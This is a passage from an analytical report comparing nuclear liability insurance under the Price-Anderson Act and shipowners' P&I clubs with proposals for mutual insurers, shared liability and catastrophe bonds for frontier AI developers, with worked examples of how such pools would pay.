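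The Supreme Court upheld the Price-Anderson Act's liability cap, then $560 million, in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), which OpenJurist lists as the leading case on 42 U.S.C. § 2210. The Court thought the cap was a reasonable way for Congress to encourage private nuclear power, partly because without the Act, accident victims would have had only an uncertain claim against a company that might go bankrupt.

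### How the Act channels liability to the operator

Any of a reactor's hundreds of suppliers could cause an accident, but the Price-Anderson Act places the financial burden on the operator. The American Nuclear Insurers policy and the retrospective premiums cover anyone legally liable for the accident, including the company that designed a faulty valve. An injured person may sue that company, but the operator's coverage pays. Some other countries allow lawsuits only against the operator.

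This arrangement spares each supplier from buying its own nuclear cover and stops insurers from committing money to the same accident several times. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2021), the industry's trade association, told the Energy Department that contractors would be much less willing to do nuclear work without this protection.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends a "limited, strict, and exclusive" liability regime for catastrophic AI accidents and cites nuclear power as the precedent. In the United States, however, state law mostly determines whether someone is liable for a nuclear accident, and strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, is not automatic. Operators must give up the defence that they were not at fault only if the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which it reserves for serious releases of radiation.

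### The extension of 2024

The Price-Anderson Act's expiry dates matter mainly for new reactors, because existing ones stay covered for as long as they operate. In 2021 the NRC recommended extending the Act by only ten years from 2025, instead of the usual twenty, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). Companies were starting to deploy new reactor designs, so a shorter extension would have let Congress revisit the terms after some experience with them.

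Congress instead extended the Act by forty years, to December 31, 2065, in the Further Consolidated Appropriations Act of 2024. ANI's published history gives 2064, but the regulator's date is more reliable. Congress can still amend the Act at any time, but it has given up the deadline that used to force a review.

### Who makes the operators pay

ANI administers the retrospective premiums but cannot close a power plant, as the NRC can. The NRC requires operators to show that they could pay the premiums. If an operator defaults, the NRC may pay on its behalf and recover the money later. The Act lets the NRC write strong terms into such a guarantee, including a lien on the plant and its revenue and the operator's consent to automatic loss of its licence. The NRC may also reduce a year's charge for a company with several reactors if the full amount would cause undue hardship, but the company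 must pay the difference later, with interest.

These powers make the insurers' domiciles much less important than they were for National Warranty or Global Hawk. Federal law fixes the amount of cover, decides who benefits from it and sends the lawsuits to federal court. About 97 percent of the $16.3 billion would come from the operators, so an insurer's solvency matters only for the rest.

ANI is domiciled in Connecticut, whose insurance department examines it every five years. At the end of November 2020, ANI had $803 million of assets and had set aside only $3.6 million for claims and related expenses. Its largest liabilities, about $726 million, were reserves for returning past premiums. The examiners found no material problem with its reserves or pricing. Hartford Business Journal's *Cass looks to maintain American Nuclear Insurers' expertise pipeline* describes ANI as "authorized in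 all 50 states and the District of Columbia", though the Missouri Department of Insurance's *American Nuclear Insurers* classifies it as an advisory organization. Each policy names member insurers licensed in the state where ANI issues it, so a claimant's rights don't depend on Connecticut alone.

It is less clear which regulator supervises NEIL. AM Best (2024) gives its location as Wilmington, Delaware, while Wikipedia's *Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited* describes it as based there but registered in Bermuda. Wherever its head office is, its main supervisor is the Bermuda Monetary Authority if it is licensed in Bermuda, or Delaware's insurance department if it is licensed in Delaware.

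The doubt is tolerable because the NRC sets the minimum cover itself. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, it began requiring property insurance for each site, now at least $1.06 billion, so that operators could afford to stabilise and decontaminate a damaged reactor. The rule also protects the neighbours, since a bankrupt company might abandon a contaminated plant. NEIL is currently the only insurer that sells this cover. AM Best reported that NEIL aims to have enough money for two losses at the full policy limit.

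### What insurers paid after Three Mile Island

A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in March 1979. ANI's insurers had $140 million of cover available. Their adjusters had money ready by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. The adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return any unspent money, and families returned several thousand dollars. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

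The insurers later settled a class action by residents for economic losses. The last litigation over the accident ended in 2003, after 24 years. In total, the insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the available cover, and never needed the operators' retrospective premiums.

The Three Mile Island accident is good evidence that a specialist insurer can pay evacuated families quickly, but such claims are small and easy to check. A person who develops cancer ten years later has to prove that radiation caused it, and the insurer has a strong incentive to dispute this. The accident also provides little evidence about how insurers would handle a disaster that destroys homes, because the public's losses were modest compared with the damage to the plant.

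### Inspections, premiums and peer review

A mutual has a direct reason to reduce accidents, because its policyholders pay for them. According to AM Best, NEIL's loss prevention department works with members, supported by a panel of staff and contract nuclear engineers. Trout reports that NEIL also requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded after Three Mile Island. INPO's inspectors visit plants and compare their practices.

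Under the membership rule of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a company that left the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could lose its place in NEIL, and no other insurer offers the $1.06 billion of property cover that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires. Peer review by competitors therefore has the force of a licence condition, although no statute requires INPO membership.

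INPO has used its influence at least once against a company's leaders. Trout cites the political scientist Joseph Rees's 1996 book *Hostages of Each Other*, which describes a utility that did not heed INPO's warnings. INPO took the unusual step of sharing the warnings with the utility's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. This is the clearest sign that peer review can discipline a plant, but it is evidence about INPO rather than NEIL, whose part was to require INPO membership.

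The evidence on premiums concerns ANI, which is not a mutual. ANI's engineers inspect each site and calculate an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the premium. Trout reports that the factor correlates with the NRC's reports and INPO's safety index, so ANI's engineers apparently recognise the plants that other inspectors also consider weak. The correlation does not show that the surcharge made any of those plants safer.

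A premium surcharge alone probably could not push a reactor operator to improve safety. The average site paid about $1.5 million in premiums in 2025, so even a 20 percent surcharge would cost only $300,000. A single large reactor that sells 8 million megawatt-hours at $40 each brings in $320 million a year in revenue. An inspection report that reaches the company's board is likely to matter more than the surcharge.

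Insurers may have judged the danger better than the government did. A 1981 study estimated from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The government's main study, from 1975, had estimated once in 20,000. According to Trout, a 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. But premiums also have to cover expenses, profit and a margin for uncertainty, so the calculation overstates how often insurers expected an accident, and the accuracy of their figure may be partly due to caution.

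American plants became safer after the 1979 accident, but the NRC tightened its rules in the same period, and INPO and NEIL both began work within about a year. Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, treats the results as the work of a partnership between the government, insurers and power companies. That description is fair, and the overlap between their efforts makes NEIL's own contribution very hard to measure. Researchers also have no uninsured plants to compare, because every American nuclear plant belongs to NEIL.

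### Whether the cap subsidises operators

The Congressional Research Service reported in 2018 that critics have called the cap an unjustified subsidy that distorts energy markets. *Nuclear Power* (2026), from the free-market research institute AIER, argues that market conditions should determine both insurance and safety. Critics can argue that reactors are not worth building if investors would not build them while facing the full cost of an accident.

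The size of the subsidy depends on two numbers that nobody knows well, the yearly chance *p* that a reactor has an accident larger than the cap and the average damage *D* from such an accident. With a cap *C*, the expected subsidy per reactor each year is

*p* × (*D* − *C*).

If accidents that exceed the liability cap do $100 billion of damage on average, about $84 billion of that is above the cap. At one such accident every million reactor-years, the subsidy is a trivial $84,000 or so per reactor each year. At one every 10,000 reactor-years, it is $8.4 million, or roughly $1 for each megawatt-hour the reactor sells. Horst's doctoral dissertation, *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, models these subsidies and identifies errors in earlier work on their definition, effects and size, so any single estimate deserves suspicion.

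Defenders of the Act argue that the public benefits in return. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told Congress in December 2021 that the Act provides for "prompt and equitable resolution" of claims. Trout adds that bankruptcy already limits what any company can pay, so compulsory insurance and a cap well above the operator's own wealth together improve on ordinary liability.

An example supports his view on compensation. Suppose a company has one reactor and $10 billion of other assets, and an accident does $20 billion of damage to the public. Without the Act, the injured could collect at most $10.5 billion, even if the company still bought ANI's policy and had to give up everything it owned. With the Act, they would collect $16.3 billion.

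The same example weakens his argument on safety. Without the Act, the company would lose everything, but under it the company owes the public at most $165.9 million beyond its insurance, and the owners of the other 94 reactors pay the rest. The company would still lose the reactor and its future income, and NEIL would replace only part of that. Its managers would probably lose their jobs. Even so, the Act replaces much of the fear of liability with supervision by the NRC, INPO and the insurers. Whether that is a good bargain depends on how well they supervise, and there is little evidence on NEIL's own effect.

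### Whether the operators would pay

The inspections, policies and claims office have been used in practice, but no accident has ever triggered the retrospective premiums, which make up nearly all of the promised $15 billion. Three Mile Island is the only accident that has led to large liability payments under the Act, according to the Insurance Information Institute's *Insurance for Nuclear Accidents*.

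The NRC's staff nevertheless think that ANI's policy and the operators' premiums together ensure substantial funds for claims. The yearly limit of $24.7 million helps, since it is less than a tenth of the $320 million in revenue in the earlier example. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), the NRC's report to Congress, also compared possible charges with the cash flow of selected power companies, and the NRC then proposed no major change to the Act.

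A company's accounts from a normal year are a weak guide to its finances after a disaster. Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima, and most stayed closed for years. If American regulators did the same, operators would owe premiums on plants that were earning nothing, and the threat to revoke a licence would lose most of its force. Utilities with regulated prices could ask their state commissions for permission to pass the cost on to customers, but companies that sell power in competitive markets could not count on recovering it. The NRC would have to cover any defaults with money that Congress would first have to provide.

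## Shipowners' mutual liability clubs

Shipowners have pooled their liability to third parties since 1855, about a century longer than nuclear operators, through mutual insurers called protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs. A club pays when a member's ship injures people, spills oil, loses cargo or hits a pier, while ordinary marine insurers cover the ship itself. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026), which proposes similar pools for AI, traces the first club to a British statute of 1854 that exposed shipowners to claims marine insurers did not want to cover. Twelve clubs now make up the International Group, which covers about 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to The Royal Gazette.

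### What members pay, and when

The members of a club insure one another. At the start of the policy year, on February 20, the club charges each member a "call", based mainly on the size and type of the member's ships and its claims record. If the year's claims cost more than expected, the board can levy a supplementary call on everyone who was insured that year. The club keeps the year's accounts open for about three years while claims develop.

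A member that leaves early can pay a release call to end its liability for later demands. West P&I, one of the twelve clubs, currently sets it at 7.5 percent of the call for 2024/25 and 15 percent for each of the next two years. An owner that paid $400,000 in each of the three years could leave for $150,000 and owe nothing more. Unlike Oil Insurance Limited's exit charge for property losses, a release call is only an estimate, and if old claims turn out worse, the remaining members pay the difference. A club with thousands of ships can take that risk, but in a pool of five members, one bad estimate could be very expensive for the other four.

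Regulators let clubs count some money that members have not yet paid towards their required capital. London P&I Club's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) records that the British supervisor allowed the club to count $61.6 million of possible supplementary calls, on top of reserves of $192.4 million. The club's mutual members have ships totalling 51.1 million gross tons (a measure of a ship's size), so the calls would come to about $1.20 a ton. For a ship of 50,000 tons that is $60,000, which most shipowners could pay even in a bad year.

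### A $2 billion claim, layer by layer

The clubs compete for members but share their largest claims under a pooling agreement, and they buy reinsurance together. UK P&I Club (2025) sets out the terms for 2026/27. A container ship might, for example, wreck a port terminal and leave its owner owing $2 billion. If this is the first large claim of the year, the money comes from the following sources, leaving aside the owner's deductible.

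| Part of the claim | Who pays | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First $10 million | The owner's club | $10 million |
| $10 million to $100 million | All twelve clubs | $90 million |
| $100 million to $750 million | The clubs' captive, Hydra | $103.6 million |
| | Reinsurers | $546.4 million |
| $750 million to $1.5 billion | Reinsurers | $750 million |
| $1.5 billion to $2.35 billion | Reinsurers | $500 million |
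| $2.35 billion to $3.35 billion | Reinsurers, under a separate "overspill" contract | Nothing |
| Above $3.35 billion | All members of all the clubs | Nothing |

Each club's share of the $90 million pool depends on the amount and type of its business. Hydra, a Bermuda captive that the clubs own together, bears the part of the pool above $30 million. The International Group of P&I Clubs explains that Hydra keeps a separate account for each club, so one club's money cannot be used to pay another's debts. In the layer above the pool, Hydra also bears the first $103.6 million each year that would otherwise fall on the main group of reinsurers. The clubs use Hydra to keep premium they would otherwise pay to reinsurers.

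The clubs and Hydra pay $203.6 million of the $2 billion, and outside reinsurers, led by XL's successor AXA XL, pay the remaining 90 percent or so. The clubs' main achievement at this level is persuading reinsurers to sell so much cover so cheaply. A container ship's owner pays $1.02 per gross ton for the year, or about $97,000 for a 95,000-ton ship, towards more than $3 billion of cover. AI developers could easily copy this layered structure, but nobody offers them the reinsurance.

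The last resort is the overspill call, a charge on every member of every club for a claim that exhausts the reinsurance. According to Skuld's *Renewal Update 2 policy year 2026/27*, the charge is limited to 2.5 percent of each ship's "property limitation fund", the most that its owner would normally owe for property damage under a 1976 treaty. The treaty sets that amount by tonnage, in Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), a unit based on several major currencies. For a ship of 50,000 tons it is about 7.6 million SDRs, so the owner would owe at most about 190,000 SDRs toward another owner's claim, or $266,000 if an SDR is worth $1.40. Afroze puts the most that these charges could raise in total at about $9 billion.

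Some claims have lower limits. Skuld's cover for oil pollution stops at $1 billion, so the policy would cover only half of a $2 billion claim from a tanker spill.

### The Baltimore bridge

The clubs first used the overspill reinsurance after the container ship *Dali* lost power in March 2024 and brought down Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge, killing six construction workers. The ship's owner and manager settled with Maryland for $2.25 billion, according to gCaptain's *Record $2.25 Billion Settlement Reached in Baltimore Key Bridge Collapse Case*. They had already settled a federal claim for $102 million and a claim by the bridge's insurer for $350 million, as The Maritime Executive's *Insurer Pays Out $350M to Dali's Owner/Operator Before Trial Starts* reported.

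The clubs expect the MV Dali accident to cost more than $2.8 billion. Rosanes reported in *MV Dali pushes P&I market into uncharted overspill territory* that about $300 million of the overspill reinsurance was left. This is consistent with that year's terms, under which the reinsurance ran out at $3.1 billion. One reinsurer at first declined to pay $180 million. The clubs advanced the money until it agreed to pay, and no shipowner received an overspill call.

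The clubs could afford to do this because together they hold about $6.8 billion of reserves, according to Gallagher's *P&I Mid-Year Review 2026* (2026). A new pool without reserves would have had to pass the loss from the reinsurer's refusal on to its members or the victims. Gallagher, a broker, thinks the final cost will probably exceed $2.8 billion. It says each club could absorb its share of an overspill, though some more easily than others.

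### Certificates that ports accept

A ship docking in Rotterdam may have a Greek owner, a Liberian flag and a London insurer. The insurer, a mutual club, needs a licence where it is domiciled and often has one or two others, but no club is licensed in every country its members' ships visit. Gard's *Reinsurance arrangements for the 2026 policy year* (2025) covers two insurers, one of them in Bermuda. The UK Club added a Dutch company in 2018, as Britain prepared to leave the European Union.

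Treaties divide the work of checking a ship's insurance. The club issues a blue card, a document confirming that it insures the ship up to the treaty's limit. The flag state, where the owner has registered the ship, relies on the card to issue an official certificate. The other states in the treaty must accept that certificate as if it were their own, and must keep out ships that lack a required certificate. An official in Rotterdam can therefore check the certificate without examining the club's accounts.

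| Treaty | Ships that need a certificate | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civil Liability Convention (1992) | Those carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo | Pollution from a tanker |
| Bunkers Convention (2001) | Those over 1,000 gross tons | Pollution from a ship's own fuel |
| Nairobi Convention (2007) | Those of 300 gross tons or more | Locating, marking and removing a wreck |

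Under all three treaties, the victim can sue the insurer directly. The insurer can't use the owner's bankruptcy or breach of the club's rules as grounds for refusing to pay, but it can refuse if the owner caused the damage by wilful misconduct. In return, the insurer's liability under the treaty stops at a fixed limit, even if the owner behaved so badly that it lost the right to limit its own.

West P&I puts the maximum liability for a tanker spill at 89.77 million SDRs, or about $126 million, for the largest ships. An international fund financed by oil importers raises the total compensation available to 203 million SDRs, and a supplementary fund pays more in countries that have joined it. The clubs accept direct lawsuits on these terms because they know the most they can lose.

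The weak point in this system is the flag state, which has to judge whether a ship's insurer is sound. It earns fees from registering ships, but a spill will probably pollute another country's coast. Similarly, a captive domicile earns premium tax on policies that protect people elsewhere. The marine insurance broker Georg Duncker warns in its *P&I Report 2025/26* (2026) that more ageing ships now sail without cover from the International Group of P&I Clubs, which raises the risk of uninsured spills.

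### The rule that members must pay first

Outside the treaties, a club's promise is much narrower. Its rules oblige it to reimburse a member only after the member has paid the victim from its own money, a condition lawyers call "pay to be paid". Clubs usually settle claims for solvent members anyway, so the rule matters mainly when a member is insolvent. If a bankrupt owner has $5 million and owes $50 million, it can never pay the full debt, so the club owes nothing and the creditors share the $5 million.

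The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the rule that a shipowner must pay a claim before its club reimburses it. It did so in 1990 in two cases decided together, *The Fanti* and *The Padre Island*. Cargo owners had won claims against shipowners that then became insolvent. A 1930 statute transferred an insolvent company's rights against its insurer to the people it had harmed, and the cargo owners argued that the clubs therefore had to pay them. The judges held that the cargo owners had received only the rights the shipowners had, and that the shipowners had no right to reimbursement because they had not paid.

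The clubs' best argument is that a mutual's money belongs to its other members, who agreed to reimburse a fellow shipowner for its payments, not to pay claims for a bankrupt one. But the rule leaves victims without insurance when the shipowner is bankrupt, which is when they most need it. Parliament changed the law in 2010. According to Covington's *Insurance Recovery UK EMEA Case Law Snapshot 2025* (2026), the new Act outlaws such clauses in non-marine policies, but in marine insurance only for claims over death or personal injury. A port or cargo owner is still in the same position as the creditors in 1990.

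After the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002 with 70,000 tonnes of fuel oil aboard, its London club paid about €22.8 million into a Spanish court, the limit under the oil pollution treaty. In 2019 Spain won a judgment of over €855 million against the club, according to HFW's *Prestige sinks arbitration agreement floats*. That was close to the $1 billion limit of the owner's policy. But an arbitrator in London had already ruled in 2013 that the club owed Spain nothing under its rules until the ship's owners or managers had paid.

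The European Union's highest court sided with Spain, reasoning that letting the arbitration block the judgment could deprive the injured party of effective compensation (Foo, *Top EU Court Says Insurer Must Pay Spanish Claim*, 2022). English courts still refused to enforce the judgment, and the UK Supreme Court declined to hear Spain's appeal in May 2025, according to Law360's *Prestige* (2025). A 2014 Spanish shipping law voids any clause that restricts a victim's direct claim under compulsory marine insurance, but *Shipping 2025* (Meana, Domínguez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the courts have not settled whether this rule binds the clubs.

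A pool of AI developers that adopted the clubs' rules would adopt this one too. A law requiring developers to insure would have to override it, as the shipping treaties do, or claimants could face the problem Renata Wadsworth had with her chiropractor's insurer.

### The American guarantees of 1994

The United States has not joined any of the three treaties. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which requires shipowners to prove to the Coast Guard that they can pay for a spill. Together with an older law on hazardous substances, it set the required amount for a large tanker at $1,500 per gross ton, or $150 million for a tanker of 100,000 tons. Most owners needed a guarantor, which claimants could sue directly.

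The clubs had given guarantees under earlier American law but declined to give them under the new Act, which barred a guarantor from raising most of the defences in its own policy. The Act also left each state free to impose unlimited liability, and an owner could lose the federal cap by breaking a federal safety rule. The clubs feared that American courts would make them pay on the guarantee as well as the policy, with honest members covering the cost of a member that had broken the rules. Their fear of unlimited liability was probably exaggerated, because a guarantor's liability under the Act is limited to the amount guaranteed. But they had no American judgments to reassure them, and one adverse ruling could have cost every club money.

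The Coast Guard issued its rules in July 1994 and gave large tankers until late December to comply. Tankers kept bringing oil to the United States, despite shipowners' warnings that they would stop, because new insurers in Bermuda, including Shoreline Mutual and the Shipowners Insurance and Guaranty Company (SIGCo), sold the required guarantees. Some big oil companies relied on their own balance sheets instead.

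The special insurers could guarantee tankers with fairly little capital because the tankers kept their ordinary club cover. A guarantor expected to lose money mainly when an owner went bankrupt and the club refused to pay. In effect, shipowners paid a second insurer to remove the pay-first rule from American spills. The episode is encouraging for supporters of insurance mandates that allow direct lawsuits against insurers, since the industry found a way to comply within months. But a developer could not add a cheap guarantee to its main policy when no insurer will sell it that policy.

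### Why ships are easier to pool than AI developers

The UK P&I Club insures 6,952 ships, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026), and the International Group as a whole insures many more. Losing one member's premium or having one bankrupt member's call go unpaid hardly matters to the Group. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so the one that caused a catastrophe might have been supplying a fifth of their pool's income.

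Clubs also learn from frequent smaller accidents. In 2025/26 the London club had 22 claims of between $500,000 and $1 million, up from nine the year before, and six larger ones totaling $29 million. Containers that collapsed in heavy weather caused two of the six. A club can use such figures to raise an owner's call or prioritize its roughly 250 yearly ship inspections. Nobody knows whether an AI developer's minor incidents predict a catastrophe in the same way.

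Accidents at sea are mostly independent. When the *Dali* lost power, no other ship did. For most risks, reinsurers therefore cover any number of large claims in a year. They make exceptions for malicious cyberattacks and pandemics, which could strike many ships at once. For the part of each cyberattack claim above $750 million, cover is limited to a total of $1.6 billion a year. If hackers caused two $2 billion accidents in one year, $2.5 billion would be above that threshold, and the clubs would have to share the $900 million that reinsurers didn't cover. A frontier AI pool would probably face a similar limit on much more of its business, because a shared flaw or a stolen model, like a cyberattack, could cause many accidents at once.

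Shipping law also limits what an owner owes, though less reliably than the treaties suggest. The *Dali*'s owner and manager asked an American court to cap their liability at about $43.7 million under an 1851 statute, but settled with Maryland for about fifty times that sum a few weeks before the trial on whether the cap applied. They have benefited more from another rule in American maritime law, which generally bars claims for lost business by people whose own property was not damaged. *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy* (Simpson, 2026) reported that a federal judge had dismissed most of the economic claims over the bridge. A similar rule in ordinary American tort law could spare an AI developer some claims for lost profits, but it would not limit what the developer owed for deaths, injuries or damaged property.

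## The proposed mutual insurer for frontier AI developers

Several writers want frontier AI developers to form a mutual insurer, even though there are few of them and their worst losses could share a cause. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (September 2026), Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani propose a mutual that would enforce safety standards, review members' accidents and pay for safety research that all members could use. They think lawsuits cannot do this work, because courts are slow and most cases end in settlements that lawyers draft, without an expert finding out what went wrong.

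All three work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance, audits and certification for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision). Kvist and Dattani are among its founders, according to Fortune (2025), and VentureBeat lists Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, among AIUC's investors. AIUC could earn money by writing a mutual's standards or inspecting its members, but it might also lose money because a mutual would take the largest customers for catastrophe cover away from commercial insurers.

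AIUC also led a longer report in July, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) call a mutual a promising way to insure the worst accidents, but they give it one paragraph in a discussion they describe as preliminary. Of the 37 authors, 14 work for AIUC, the insurers QBE and Generali, or the brokers Aon and Tysers. Others work for OpenAI and Anthropic, which would be members of the mutual. Apart from Trout, the authors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

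### The case for a mutual

After talking with insurers, Trout concluded that a few companies might sell a frontier developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit each year. A $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, at least twelve times the usual rate for cyber insurance. Trout expects the commercial market to fail for cover much above $500 million. He would require each developer to carry about $2 billion or more, so developers would have to provide most of the money themselves.

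A mutual commits developers' money before an accident and makes careful companies contribute when a competitor cannot pay. It does not increase the total amount the developers could pay as a group.

The mutual would also have a stronger reason than most insurers to inspect its customers. An insurer entering a new market usually sells small policies and adjusts its prices as claims come in, but it cannot learn that way about a disaster that might ruin it the first time. Trout expects an insurer with billions of dollars at stake on a handful of customers to study how accidents could happen before they do. The mutual could borrow engineers from developers, and it could refuse cover to a developer that lacked basic safeguards, as cyber insurers do with companies that protect accounts by password alone.

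Trout argues that even if the inspectors could not tell a careful developer from a careless one, the mutual could charge each member by the scale of its operations. A developer that doubled the number of agents in use would pay more, which would give it a reason to expand more slowly but not to make each agent safer.

One argument for the mutual is that it could fund safety research that no developer would pay for alone. Suppose a new safety method costs $60 million to develop, and each of the six leading developers could copy it and save $20 million in expected losses. A developer that funded the work alone would lose $40 million, but a mutual could charge each member $10 million for the same $20 million in savings. However, nobody can estimate the savings well, and a company that finds a valuable method may prefer to keep it to itself.

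Trout reports that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers reducing accidents involve mutuals. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, cite the fire mutual Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. But houses burned often enough for the insurer to learn which ones survived. The best-known cases are also the successful ones. The risk retention groups that failed were owned by their policyholders too, many of whom did not know they were owners.

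### Six developers and a $10 billion loss

Suppose six frontier developers form a pool. Each pays $500 million into a fund, for a total of $3 billion, and promises a retrospective premium of up to $2 billion if a loss exhausts the fund. One member's model then injures thousands of people, causing $10 billion in claims. The accident bankrupts that member, because its customers leave and its lenders demand repayment, so it cannot pay its retrospective premium.

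The fund pays the first $3 billion. The other five members owe the remaining $7 billion, or $1.4 billion each. In general, if *n* members each pay *a* in advance and owe up to *b* afterwards, and the accident bankrupts one of them, the most the pool can pay is

*n* × *a* + (*n* − 1) × *b*.

For this pool the limit is 6 × $0.5 billion + 5 × $2 billion, or $13 billion.

| Damage | The fund pays | Each surviving member owes | Left unpaid |
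| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2 billion | $2 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $3 billion | $1.4 billion | Nothing |
| $13 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion | $87 billion |

After a $100 billion catastrophe, the pool would pay victims 13 cents for each dollar of damage. They would receive 2 cents if the developer at fault carried only the $2 billion of cover that Trout proposes as a minimum. That minimum would do little for victims of the worst disasters, so its main value would have to come from inspection.

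The pool would also be weak for some time after the $10 billion loss. The fund would be empty, and the five surviving members would each have only $600 million of their promised contributions left to pay. If a second accident soon bankrupted another member, the remaining four could contribute at most $2.4 billion.

More than three-quarters of the $13 billion consists of promises by companies that might dispute them. If one of the five refused to pay its $1.4 billion, the other four would owe $1.75 billion each. If two refused, the remaining three would reach their $2 billion limits, and the pool would pay only $9 billion of the $10 billion. Banks could guarantee the promises through letters of credit. Each guarantee would cost $20 million a year at a 1 percent fee, but a bank might ask a young, unprofitable company to deposit much of the $2 billion as security.

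At a 10 percent cost of capital, a member's $500 million in the fund costs it $50 million a year, not counting any income the fund earns. Insurers might charge the same amount for a policy that covers only $500 million. The member also has to pay for other companies' accidents. If each developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss, a member has nearly a 5 percent chance each year of losing its $500 million and owing another $1.4 billion because of a competitor's accident, which costs it about $95 million a year on average.

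In return, the pool pays the member's victims. A developer that would go bankrupt after its own accident gains little from this, because most of the benefit goes to the people it injured. Developers therefore have little reason to form such a pool voluntarily, so Trout's proposal depends on a law requiring the coverage.

The pool changes how much its members gain from being careful. Suppose a precaution costs $30 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. Outside the pool, a developer that could pay the whole loss would save $100 million a year on average, so it would buy the precaution. If it joined the pool and stayed solvent after the accident, it would bear a sixth of the loss and save only about $17 million. It would no longer have reason to buy the precaution, but its five competitors would together save $83 million, so they would have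 good reason to insist on it. A pool that can't inspect its members or impose rules on them could therefore make accidents more likely.

Joining the pool does less harm when the developer is judgment-proof. A developer with only $2 billion to lose would have saved $20 million a year outside the pool, so joining hardly weakens its incentive.

### Pools for companies that use AI

Afroze proposes several pools, modelled on the shipowners' clubs, in place of one mutual for developers. The first three would serve finance, health care and human resources. Members would include both the companies that sell AI systems and those that use them. Membership would be compulsory above a threshold, such as 10,000 employment decisions a year made with AI, to stop safer companies from staying out and leaving the pool with the worst risks.

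A person harmed by an AI system would claim directly from the pool without having to prove fault. The pool would settle common claims, such as discrimination by a hiring system, with fixed payments. It could then recover the money from a member that had broken its rules, for example by skipping a required human review of decisions. For a rejected job applicant, this is much better than suing both an employer and a software company that blame each other.

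The proposed sharing arrangement suits catastrophes less well than smaller claims. Each pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim itself, all the pools would share the part between $50 million and $500 million, and reinsurers would pay the rest. A $2 billion claim would therefore need $1.5 billion from reinsurers, who do not offer such cover. The sharing would also fail if one model caused losses in every industry at once. If each of the three pools had a $300 million claim, each would receive $250 million from the shared layer and pay $250 million into it.

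*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compares six ways to handle failures of a widely used model. It treats captives and risk retention groups as the next plausible private arrangement for industries whose members have similar AI risks, such as hospitals that use the same diagnostic software. Members would keep the small, frequent losses and buy reinsurance for the large ones. Frontier developers instead need a pool to cover large losses, because they can easily pay small claims themselves and can't find anyone to reinsure the large ones. The paper's support for risk retention groups is therefore weak evidence for a developers' pool.

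### Making competitors liable

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a law under which, if one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the others would have to cover the rest. The proposal is modeled on state guaranty funds. Friedman expects developers to respond by inspecting one another, sharing safety methods and forming mutual insurers like those many of the largest American law firms have formed to cover malpractice claims.

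If the developer at fault in the same $10 billion accident has $4 billion of assets, it pays all of that, and the other five owe the remaining $6 billion, or $1.2 billion each if they share it equally. The developer at fault loses everything before anyone else pays, so it has more reason to be careful than it would under a mutual whose fund pays first.

Friedman also considers starting the shared payments sooner if a bankrupt developer was close to a safety breakthrough or a less scrupulous company might buy its technology. The other developers' payments could then be loans that the bankrupt developer had to repay. Either condition could apply to almost any leading AI company, so an official with discretion to grant the exception would face heavy pressure to do so.

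The largest losses are harder to cover. After a $100 billion catastrophe, the other five developers would owe $19.2 billion each. Guaranty fund assessments have a ceiling, but Friedman sets none on what a developer could owe, so one developer's accident could bankrupt several careful ones. If each owed at most $2 billion, the five could pay only $10 billion, and most of the victims' losses would go unpaid, as they would under the mutual.

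Friedman would divide the bill among developers according to their riskiness, which a formula could estimate from each developer's computing power, model size and AI revenue. These figures are easy to check, but they measure a company's size, so two developers with the same figures would owe the same amount even if one tested its models far more thoroughly. All the pressure to be careful would therefore have to come from competitors and from each developer's fear of bankruptcy.

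Friedman answers the worry about carelessness by arguing that judgment-proof companies already take risks at the public's expense, and that moving the cost to competitors at least places it on companies with the skill to notice the danger. This argument is persuasive if competitors can inspect one another's laboratories and force changes there, but much weaker if they can only express concern.

### Catastrophe bonds

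Reti and Weil (2026) argue in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* that catastrophe bonds could cover extreme AI losses that traditional insurance can't handle, and could push developers towards tougher safety standards. In a catastrophe bond, investors put money in a trust and receive interest well above the usual rate. If a specified disaster happens, they lose some or all of the money, which goes towards claims. Otherwise, they get the money back when the bond ends.

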